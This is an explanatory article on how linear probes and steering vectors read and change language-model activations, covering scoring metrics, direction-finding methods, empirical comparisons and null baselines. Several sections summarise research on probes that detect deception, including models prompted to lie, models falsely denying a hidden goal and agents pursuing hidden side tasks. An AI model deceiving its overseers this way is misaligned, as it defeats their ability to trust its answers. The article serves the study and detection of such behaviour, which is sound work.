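# Validity Criteria for Linear Probes and Steering Vectors as Readouts of a Model's Internal States

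## Probes, steering vectors and the claims they can support

Linear probes are among the least compute-intensive tools in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A researcher takes the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text, finds a direction in the space of those numbers along which some property varies, and treats the position of a new text along that direction as a measurement of the property. The property might be the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement, or whether the model is deceiving its user. A steering vector pushes the model along such a direction to change its behaviour. Both methods are easy to understand, but it is much harder to determine what conclusions a good result with either of them supports.

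### Activations, the residual stream and projection

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, passes these vectors through a stack of layers (a few dozen in most models), and uses the last vector to predict the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and 5,376 in the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models.

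In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer reads the activation it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the stream at a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all attention blocks (which move information between positions) and feed-forward blocks (which work on one position at a time) up to that layer. Because the model works by adding vectors to this stream, a researcher can add one too.

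A direction is a vector of length 1, and projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, an operation known as the dot product. Take an activation with only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), and a direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), whose length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then

w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

A second activation, (1, 5, −1), gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.2. The 5 makes no difference because w has a zero in that position. A projection keeps only an activation's position along one axis, and that position is the readout.

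### One vector, two uses

A linear probe adds a constant to the projection: score = w·h + b. The constant moves the cut-off to zero. With b = −2, the two activations above score 1.6 and −2.2, so the probe assigns the property only to the first. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the activations, and fits a classifier to them, usually a logistic regression. The model is left unchanged. The fitted w rarely has length 1, but dividing w and b by that length only rescales the score. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced these probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Language researchers quickly adopted the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as its heyday.

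Steering changes an activation h to h + αv while the model runs, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the version that needs only a pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream, and got affectionate continuations of the prompt "I hate you because".

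The same vector can serve as both a probe and a steering vector. If the steering vector v is the probe's unit vector w, then w·(h + αw) = w·h + α, so the readout rises by exactly α. With α = 2, the example activation becomes (3.2, 1, 4.6) and its readout goes from 3.6 to 5.6. This is arithmetic and would hold for a random direction. Whether the model then writes anything different has to be tested, and a vector that is good for probing or steering is generally not the best for the other. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, and in 59 of the 60 combinations the best probe was not the best steering direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports angles of 78 to 83 degrees between detection and intervention directions in the small models it covers. Two random directions in a space of thousands of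 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so these angles indicate a weak but real relation.

### Scoring a readout

Suppose three deceptive answers have readouts of 4, 3 and 2, and three honest ones have 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Accuracy is the share of answers on the correct side of a threshold. A threshold of 2.25 sorts four of the six correctly, and one of 1.75 sorts five, so accuracy depends on the choice of threshold. It also depends on the mix of cases. If 99% of answers are honest, a probe that labels every answer honest is 99% accurate.

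AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, the deceptive answer scores higher than the honest one in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 2 against 2.5), so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score ranks the examples backwards, so it still carries information about the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006, and reversing its sign would give 0.994.

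D-prime is the gap between the two class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. Here the means are 3 and 1.5 and each class has a standard deviation of 1, so d-prime is 1.5. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. D-primes of 1, 2 and 3 then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. D-prime is more informative than AUROC near the ceiling, because two probes whose AUROCs both round to 1.00 can have very different d-primes, and so very different margins for error.

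All three measures compare the readout with a set of labels. They can mean no more than the labels do.

### Five claims about one deception probe

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes to detect deception in four Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under one of two system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation: one asked for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. On held-out examples the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. A reader might take that number to support any of these claims:

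1. Deception is decodable: a probe can recover the label from the activations.
2. The readout tracks deception, and not a confound, meaning some other property that varies with the label in these data.
3. It continues to track deception on new data.
4. The model uses the information when it produces its answer.
5. The readout is good enough to act on, for instance by blocking an answer or calling in a person.

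The AUROC supports the claim of decodability and none of the others.

Kumar's follow-up shows how a property can be decodable while the readout tracks something else. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. If the probe measured deceptive answers, it should have done worse on these examples, but in the 27-billion-parameter model its AUROC was 0.998 for them and 1.000 for the examples where the model did answer falsely. The probe seems to detect that the prompt asked for lies. Kumar leaves open that it detects an intention to deceive, but thinks recognition of the prompt is more likely, and these numbers make that hard to dispute.

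A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still respond to a confound, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, and let N be a confound that is also 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every deceptive answer above every honest one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only T + 0.5N changes when the confound changes and the deception does not. Klein found the same problem in real probes. Several probes for a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service were trained on data in which opinions of service and food usually agreed, and their AUROCs were statistically equivalent. When an edit reversed only the opinion of the food, their service scores moved by 54 to 83% of the distance between the two service classes, depending on the probe.

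It is also unclear whether the labels denote deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that many supposed examples could equally be role-play, a trained reflex, or a case where the prompt changed what the model believes. Kumar's models lied because a prompt told them to, which is close to role-play. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a narrower target, knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to label, but the target leaves out true statements that mislead.

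Even a probe that tracks deception in its training data could fail on other data, because another kind of deception may lie along a different direction. Kumar's probe for deception in role-played conversations perfectly separated its own test examples in the largest model. But on a set of cases where the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief, the probe's AUROC was 0.222, so it mostly ranked them backwards. Such a failure does not show whether the probe tracked a confound from the start or measured only one kind of deception.

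Changes of style lowered the question-answering probe's performance more. Its AUROC fell to an average of 0.485 when prompts asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write in styles such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's. Kumar blames narrow training data, and a probe trained on varied styles did reach 0.983 on styles not in its training data. But that second experiment used a different layer, where the ordinary probe, trained without varied styles, already averaged about 0.92 over the same styles, so most of the recovery seems to come from the choice of layer.

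A readout can also stay accurate on new data even if the model doesn't use the information being read. For example, a prompt that asks for lies may leave a trace in the activations at every later position, and a probe could detect that trace across datasets even if the model composed its answers from other information. Similarly, Jayabahu concedes that in an experiment where the prompt states the secret that the model must reveal or falsify, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a general finding from experiments that delete the information a probe reads and then measure behaviour. They show that a probe's success need not correlate with how much the task depends on the probed property.

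In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled gains and losses from ones still open, a distinction that affects how people gamble. The direction also separated the two on held-out prompts, including a set written by another model. Steering along it, at several strengths and in both directions, did not change the model's median wager or median risk rating. However, steering along a near-identical direction barely changed how the model classified the same scenarios as settled or open, so the intervention may have been too weak to show whether the direction affects gambling.

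Finally, a readout may be too inaccurate to act on even if the model uses the information it reads. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor runs at only one. Where deception is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most alarms false. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probe to models that denied having a hidden goal, some truthfully and some not. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on how many honest answers there are and what happens to those that are flagged. A claim about a readout also doesn't always require the claims before it. A readout that reliably accompanies deception is useful for monitoring even if the model would lie just as well without the information it reads.

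### Why probes are usually linear

Whether a property counts as decodable depends on how much the probe may compute. Alain and Bengio observe that no layer adds information about the input, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output. A sufficiently powerful probe can therefore recover anything the input determines about as well from the first layer as from any later one, so a positive result is almost no evidence about what the model has done. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of the same file as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe tests only whether a single weighted sum of a layer's activations can retrieve the property.

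A small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello shows why it is useful to restrict probes to linear ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. More flexible probes had recovered the colours, but they could do so by combining ownership with whose turn it was, a step performed by the probe itself. The linear probe's failure was more useful because it showed that the researchers had described the board in the wrong terms.

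A probe's linearity does not guarantee that its accuracy reflects what the model has learned. In one of Alain and Bengio's tests, on images of handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe on language can score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work from 2020 for the view that a probe's simplicity does not by itself justify an inference about the model.

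The case for simple probes is also weaker when the only aim is detection. The strongest probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained is a small transformer that takes input from six layers and many tokens at once. On tests where an agent pursued a hidden side task, it reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. This result supports using the probe as an alarm, but it gives no reason to think that the model represents deception along a single direction, since the probe could be combining many separate cues. Extra capacity also does not always improve detection. On Kumar's question-answering data, a small neural network came within 0.001 of the linear probe's AUROC in all four models.

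## How a direction is computed and which method suits which purpose

Every linear readout has the form w·h + b, but different methods of computing w can produce very different directions from the same data. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis fit the direction that best separates examples with a property from examples without it. Direct optimisation optimises the vector to best change what the model writes. The difference in means and the principal component of paired differences are simpler summaries of how two sets of activations differ.

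All of these except direct optimisation start from labelled activations at a chosen layer and token position (often the last token).

### Difference in means

Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the examples with the property and μ₀ the mean of those without it. The difference in means is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Researchers divide δ by its length for a readout but commonly keep the length for steering, because adding δ to the mean of the negative examples gives exactly the mean of the positive examples. Turner and colleagues computed their "Love" minus "Hate" vector from one example per class. With many examples, the method is often called contrastive activation addition.

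A direction computed from averages depends on how the examples are weighted. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed directions from transcripts in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools such as a web search. Some transcripts contain many more steps than others, and pooling all the steps would have given the longest transcripts the most weight. They therefore took the difference within each transcript and then averaged over transcripts.

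The difference in means ignores how much activations vary within a class. An entry whose mean differs by 1 between the classes counts the same whether it varies by 50 within each class or hardly at all.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the example has the property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. The fit usually starts from w = 0 and improves w in small steps. Each step adds the positive activations to w, weighted by 1 − p, and subtracts the negative activations, weighted by p. At the start p is 0.5 for every example, so if the classes are the same size, the first step goes exactly along δ. Later steps give more weight to the examples the probe still gets wrong, which turns w away from δ.

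Language model activations have thousands of entries, and researchers often have only hundreds of examples, so some direction almost always separates the training examples perfectly. Making w longer along that direction then keeps reducing the loss. Researchers prevent this by penalizing the length of w, which also affects its direction. A very strong penalty keeps that direction close to δ's. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty vanishes, w tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. Two papers can therefore report different directions for "a logistic probe" trained on the same data.

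### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis has an exact solution. It looks for the w that maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation entry, and the other cells hold how strongly each pair of entries varies together. This ratio is the square of d-prime along w. The solution is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

up to its length. If both classes follow bell curves with the same Σ, no other score of any kind has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression arrives at the same direction given enough data. When the covariances of the classes differ, the best boundary is curved, as *WAQS* (2026) shows, and a linear probe is only an approximation. If Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that every entry has variance 1 and no two are correlated, then Σ⁻¹δ is just δ.

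The difficulty is in estimating Σ. For activations with 5,376 entries it has about 14.5 million distinct cells, and with fewer examples than entries it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker use

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A small λ gives a direction that depends heavily on the estimated covariance, and as λ grows the direction approaches δ. This is the family of directions behind their finding that the best probe and the best steering direction almost never coincide. A given λ means nothing by itself, because models differ enormously in scale: the average variance per entry was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. They therefore state λ as a multiple of that average.

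### Principal components of paired differences

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) popularised a method based on pairs of inputs. A pair might contain the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. For each pair k, the researcher computes the difference in activations, d_k = h⁺_k − h⁻_k, and finds the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·d_k)² over all pairs. This v is the first principal component of the differences.

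Standard software for principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from the data. The mean of the differences is δ itself, so this step would remove the signal and leave only the ways in which pairs differ from one another. One variant in EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), avoids this by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both members. This leaves +d_k/2 and −d_k/2, whose mean is zero whatever δ is, so subtracting the mean has no effect.

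A principal component v also has no sign, since −v fits equally well. EasySteer compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto v and flips v if the negatives score higher. Even with the right sign, v is the direction that explains the most variance in the differences, and that variance may come from something other than the property.

### Direct optimisation

A directly optimised vector comes from the model's output. If M(h + v) is the output when v is added to the activation h, and aᵢ is the desired answer to prompt i, the vector is the v that minimises

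Σᵢ L(M(hᵢ + v), aᵢ),

where L is usually the average of −log probability over the tokens of the answer. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds v, measures the loss, computes how the loss would change with each entry of v, adjusts v, and repeats. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, add a small penalty on the length of v. Every 20 steps they compare its direction with that at the previous check, and treat it as stable once the two are almost identical.

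Optimising a direction takes far more compute than the other methods, since every step runs the model forwards and backwards. It also requires an output that expresses the property. Nwadike and colleagues study a model that solves arithmetic puzzles, and one property they examine is whether the target number can still be reached from the current position. The model's output never includes this, so they had no output to optimise for.

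The objective does not require ordinary activations with the property to lie further along v than those without it, so an optimised vector might steer well but be useless as a readout.

### An example with correlated noise

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even with only two activation entries. Suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 0), that is, only in the first entry. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

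Along δ the gap between the means is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. D-prime is therefore 1 and the AUROC is about 0.76. For the discriminant, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [5.26, −4.74; −4.74, 5.26],

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by δ gives (5.26, −4.74), or (0.74, −0.67) at length 1. Along this direction the gap shrinks to 0.74, but the standard deviation shrinks much more, to 0.32. D-prime rises to 2.29 and the AUROC to about 0.95.

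The second entry has the same mean in both classes, and on its own it would have an AUROC of 0.5. It helps because it measures the noise in the first entry. For example, suppose the negative mean is (0, 0), the positive mean is (1, 0), and the activation is (1.2, 1.3). The first entry alone suggests a positive example. But given the second entry, noise has probably raised the first by about 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which leaves only 0.03. The discriminant readout is 0.02, much closer to the negative mean's readout of 0 than to the positive mean's 0.74, so it correctly suggests a negative example.

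The table also includes the directions given by the regularised discriminant with λ = 1 and by the principal component of differences between positives and negatives paired at random.

| Method | Direction | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Regularised discriminant, λ = 1 | (0.91, −0.41) | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| Discriminant | (0.74, −0.67) | 2.29 | 0.95 |
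| Principal component, random pairs | (0.80, 0.61) | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The principal component does worst because random pairs differ mostly by noise, which is largest along the diagonal where both entries rise together. Closely matched pairs would share most of their noise, so it would cancel in the subtraction and the component would come out near (1, 0).

Steering an average negative example along the discriminant until its first entry rises by 1 takes a push of length 1.35 and moves the activation to (1, −0.9). The second entry changes by almost as much as the first, although the classes do not differ in that entry. Among real positive examples whose first entry is 1, the second entry has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the steered activation is about two standard deviations below that mean. Steering along δ instead moves the activation to (1, 0), the positive mean.

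The example shows why the best detector can be a strange vector to add to an activation, but it does not prove that the difference in means steers better. The effect of a push depends on how later layers read the activation, which the example does not specify. If those layers used the discriminant weights, a push of length 1 along the discriminant would raise their reading by 1, while an equally long push along δ would raise it by only 0.74.

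### Recovering the pattern from a probe's weights

Brain researchers had the same problem earlier when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the channels with large weights as the site of the activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two sensors. One picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. In another of their examples, a sensor with no information about the classes gets twice the weight of the informative one, and such weights could mislead a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut.

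They distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that best extracts a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe's w is a filter. To get the pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data:

a = Σₕw,

where Σₕ is the covariance over all examples, both classes together. The full formula, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies to a decoder of brain recordings, also divides by the variance of the readout. For a single direction that changes only the length of a.

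In the two-entry example with equally large classes, the difference between the class means raises the variance of the first entry from 1 to 1.25, and the other cells of the matrix stay the same. Then

a = (1.25 × 0.743 − 0.9 × 0.669, 0.9 × 0.743 − 1 × 0.669) = (0.33, 0).

The second entry becomes zero and a points along δ. Sadeghi and Becker show that for the exact discriminant, the pattern is always proportional to the difference in means.

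Someone who has the labelled activations can compute δ directly and doesn't need the correction. The correction is more useful for a probe whose weights are available but whose training labels are not, or for a regression on a continuous quantity, which has no two class means to subtract. It still requires activations from a suitable set of texts to estimate Σₕ. If a trained probe differs from the exact discriminant, the resulting pattern only approximates δ.

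The correction does not remove confounds. Each entry of the pattern a is the covariance between one activation entry and the readout, so anything correlated with the readout appears in the pattern. If every deceptive example in the data is also long, both the pattern for deception and the difference in means will include length.

### How the methods compare on real models

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *AXBENCH*. They had a language model write 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts, and computed directions at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, they measured AUROC on held-out texts. For steering, they had another language model grade the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the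 harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that fails badly on one scores near zero. For each method, they used the steering strength that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both roles | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Directly optimised vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
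| Principal component, random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means has more than twice the steering score. Both steer far less well than a prompt that asks the model for the concept. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. When they chose the dictionary entry with the best AUROC on the training data, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 and the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

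The detection scores are weaker evidence about internal states than they might seem. A classifier that used only word counts from the text, without any activations, reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues say that their list leans towards concepts tied to particular words, and for such concepts reading the model's activations adds little to reading the text. The methods might rank differently on a property like deception. The low score for principal components comes from a version that pairs examples at random, often two from the same class, so it should not count against using the method with carefully matched pairs.

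Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap between detection and steering. The models in their study begin each step with a heading that labels it as reasoning or a tool call. In Llama-3.1-70B, they computed several directions to distinguish "code" headings from "reasoning" headings, using the activation at the marker that opens the heading. They scaled all directions to the same length, added each to the activations at layer 45 to reduce tool calls, and counted the calls per problem on 200 held-out mathematics problems.

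| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Difference in means, rescaled by variance | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly but reduced tool use only modestly compared with a random direction. The difference in means was the worst detector of the three informative directions but had by far the strongest effect on tool use. The rescaled version, which accounts for each entry's variance but ignores correlations, fell between them on both measures. We would expect this pattern from the two-entry example, where each step towards better detection turns the vector further from δ.

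The set-up may partly explain the size of the gap. Chen and colleagues chose layer 45 by adding the difference in means at every layer and looking at where tool use fell, and they scaled every direction to the length of the difference in means. The probe might have done better at another layer or strength. It is still hard to argue from these numbers that a perfect AUROC predicts a strong steering effect.

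One direction may disturb the model more than another of the same length, so Sadeghi and Becker instead adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Directions nearer to the difference in means still steered more strongly, but the exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the discriminant and δ steered 27 to 56% more strongly than δ itself, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

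The difference in means does not always work best. Xu and colleagues steered two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.6% to 56.8% with the difference in means, 62.7% with a principal component, and 62.2% with an optimised vector. On open-ended questions, the difference in means did best of these three methods in both models. A fourth method, the probe direction, was the weakest in three of the four comparisons (two models, two question formats), and in one of them it made the model less accurate than no steering.

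Direct optimisation has the most uneven record, coming last at steering in the comparison by Wu and colleagues and nearly first in one of these tests. Wu and colleagues' best vector was also trained on the model's output, but it was trained for detection at the same time, because the strength of each push during training depended on the readout along the same vector. Poor results from one optimised vector therefore don't show that optimisation is a bad approach.

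### A property that no method could steer

Sometimes a property is decodable and no direction for it steers at all. Nwadike and colleagues trained a small model of 3 million parameters on a number puzzle, in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and may back up after a wrong turn. The model solved about 71% of puzzles. A linear probe could predict from its activations whether the final answer would be correct, and the AUROC rose through the solution to about 0.94 at the end. (By then the model has written most of its solution, so the late figures are less surprising than the early ones, which were also above chance.)

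They then steered with probe directions, differences in means and directly optimised vectors, at many positions and in many parts of the model. When they steered at the attention heads on 256 test puzzles, no method corrected more than 5 answers. The difference in means corrected 5 and made 4 right answers wrong, while the optimised vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. The probe direction, applied at all 22 heads, corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

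The vectors changed the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked, but they didn't make it better at the puzzle. One plausible reason is that a steering vector pushes the model in the same direction on every puzzle, while the correct next move differs from puzzle to puzzle. A signal that means "this is going wrong" need not contain any information about what would be right. The optimised vectors also had little opportunity to improve the search itself, because Nwadike and colleagues trained them to make a correct final answer more likely after a solution the model had already written.

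With 256 puzzles, the test could have missed a gain of one or two percentage points, and a model this small may not resemble a large one. Still, the failure of the optimised vectors makes it more likely that no single fixed vector would work. If only the probe had failed, the obvious explanation would be that it had found the wrong direction, but the vectors trained for the correct answer failed too.

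### Choosing a method

For detection, researchers usually train a probe because, unlike the difference in means, it can use correlations in the noise. This advantage depends on having enough data to estimate those correlations. With 144 examples per concept, the probes of Wu and colleagues did no better than the difference in means, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the probe only if it does better on held-out examples. The researcher should choose the length penalty λ on a validation set separate from the final test set.

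The difference in means is the usual choice for intervention. It takes little compute, moves activations towards regions where real examples lie, and steered better than a probe in most of these comparisons. It is also especially relevant to removing a property, because Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the class means are equal. They also derived the smallest edit that makes the means equal. Principal components are worth trying where closely matched pairs are available, and direct optimisation is worth trying where the desired output is easy to specify and the compute required is acceptable.

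Many systems that both detect and intervene can use a different vector for each job. A monitor can read an activation with the probe's w and, if the readout crosses a threshold, push along δ. The same vector has to do both only when the researcher wants to claim that the readout measures what the intervention changes. That claim requires testing the vector's AUROC on held-out examples and its effect on behaviour at a strength that does limited damage elsewhere. A paper that reports the AUROC of a probe and the steering effect of a difference in means has tested each direction for only one job, so it hasn't shown that either can do both.

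## Testing a direction against chance

Logistic regression and the difference in means both return a direction for any set of labels, even if a coin flip decided each one. Language model activations have so many entries that a trained probe will usually fit random labels perfectly. To treat a direction as a signal, researchers have to show that it does better than a null baseline, which is the same procedure run where no signal should exist. Different null baselines rule out different explanations of a good score.

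### Why training accuracy means little

A straight line on a sheet of paper can separate any three points that don't all lie on one line, however they are labeled. It can't always separate four, such as the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners don't. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on).

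This follows from counting unknowns. A linear probe has d weights and a constant. Suppose a researcher wants a score of exactly 1 on each positive example and −1 on each negative one:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution for every y, so any labelling has a probe that fits it.

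Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, has activations with 2,304 entries. A linear probe on these activations can reach 100% training accuracy for every possible labelling of 100 prompts, and for half of all possible labellings of 4,610 prompts.

Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out examples, and how they split the data matters. Suppose the prompts come from ten templates, and statements are mostly true in some templates and mostly false in others. A random split puts examples from every template in both the training and test sets, so a probe that only recognises templates will do well on the test set. Keeping all examples from a template or topic in the same set prevents this. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses five test folds made up of complete groups and does its preprocessing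 separately for each fold, which keeps information about the test examples out of training.

Held-out scores still vary by chance. If a readout carries no information, its AUROC on 50 positive and 50 negative test examples has a standard deviation of about 0.058 around 0.5, so roughly one such probe in 20 scores above 0.6. Kumar's AUROCs of 0.998 are far outside this range. A score of 0.65, or the best of many scores, needs a more careful comparison with chance.

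### Null baselines and what they rule out

| Null baseline | What the researcher randomises | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which example has which label | Would the pipeline score as well if the labels were unrelated to the activations? |
| Control task | The label of each word, kept fixed across its occurrences | Could the probe have memorised a label for each word? |
| Randomly initialised network | The model's weights | Did the model's training contribute to the score? |
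| Random directions | The direction | Would an arbitrary direction do as well? |
| Covariance-matched random directions | The direction, in proportion to the spread of the activations | Would any direction with a lot of variance do as well? |

The researcher has to refit the probe each time the labels are shuffled. Shuffling only the test labels and keeping the original probe would show how much the score of one fixed direction varies, but not how much the fitting adds. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, describes a shortcut for probes fitted by least squares. The held-out predictions of such a probe are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so each new shuffle takes only one multiplication, and 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic probes need a full refit each time. Any other step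 that uses the labels also has to be repeated for each shuffle. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) describes a test that repeats the whole protocol for every shuffle, using the same 20 train–test splits.

The shuffle should also keep examples from the same group together. Suppose there are ten topics, five with only positive examples and five with only negative ones. Shuffling labels across individual prompts would break up the topics and make the null baseline too easy to beat, so the researcher has to shuffle labels across whole topics. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten topics positive. Swapping the two class names doesn't change a probe's accuracy, which leaves 126 distinct results, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Adding more prompts per topic would not lower this minimum.

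Sometimes the labels should be shuffled within groups instead. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) shuffles labels only within each protein when testing probes that predict which parts of a protein form a pocket. Pockets differ in size from protein to protein, and shuffling across proteins would even out those sizes, which would lower the null scores for reasons unrelated to the probe.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe has memorised individual words. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "dog" is a noun, which would help it on new sentences that contain "dog". After a shuffle, each occurrence of "dog" has its own random label, so memorising the word no longer helps. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead gives each word one random label and keeps it the same at every occurrence. A probe can do well on this control task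 only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 97% on the real task and 72% on the control task, while a neural network scores 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 25 and 5 percentage points. The network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising, so its 97% is weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's. The method requires units, such as words, that occur in both the training and the test data.

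The cosine between two directions measures how closely they agree, and random directions show how large it tends to be by chance. If v is a fixed unit vector and u is a random one, we can choose axes so that v lies along the first, which makes their cosine the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries sum to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so the average square of each is 1/d and the typical size of the cosine, its standard deviation, is 1/√d. For d = 2,304 that is 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.1 between two probe directions would be nearly five standard deviations from zero.

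That calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations vary much more along some axes than others, and fitted directions often align with those axes. A covariance-matched random direction is a random vector drawn with the same covariance as the activations and scaled to length 1. If the activations spread evenly over only 25 of their 2,304 dimensions, two such directions have a typical cosine of 1/√25 = 0.2, so the cosine of 0.1 that seemed almost impossible would be ordinary.

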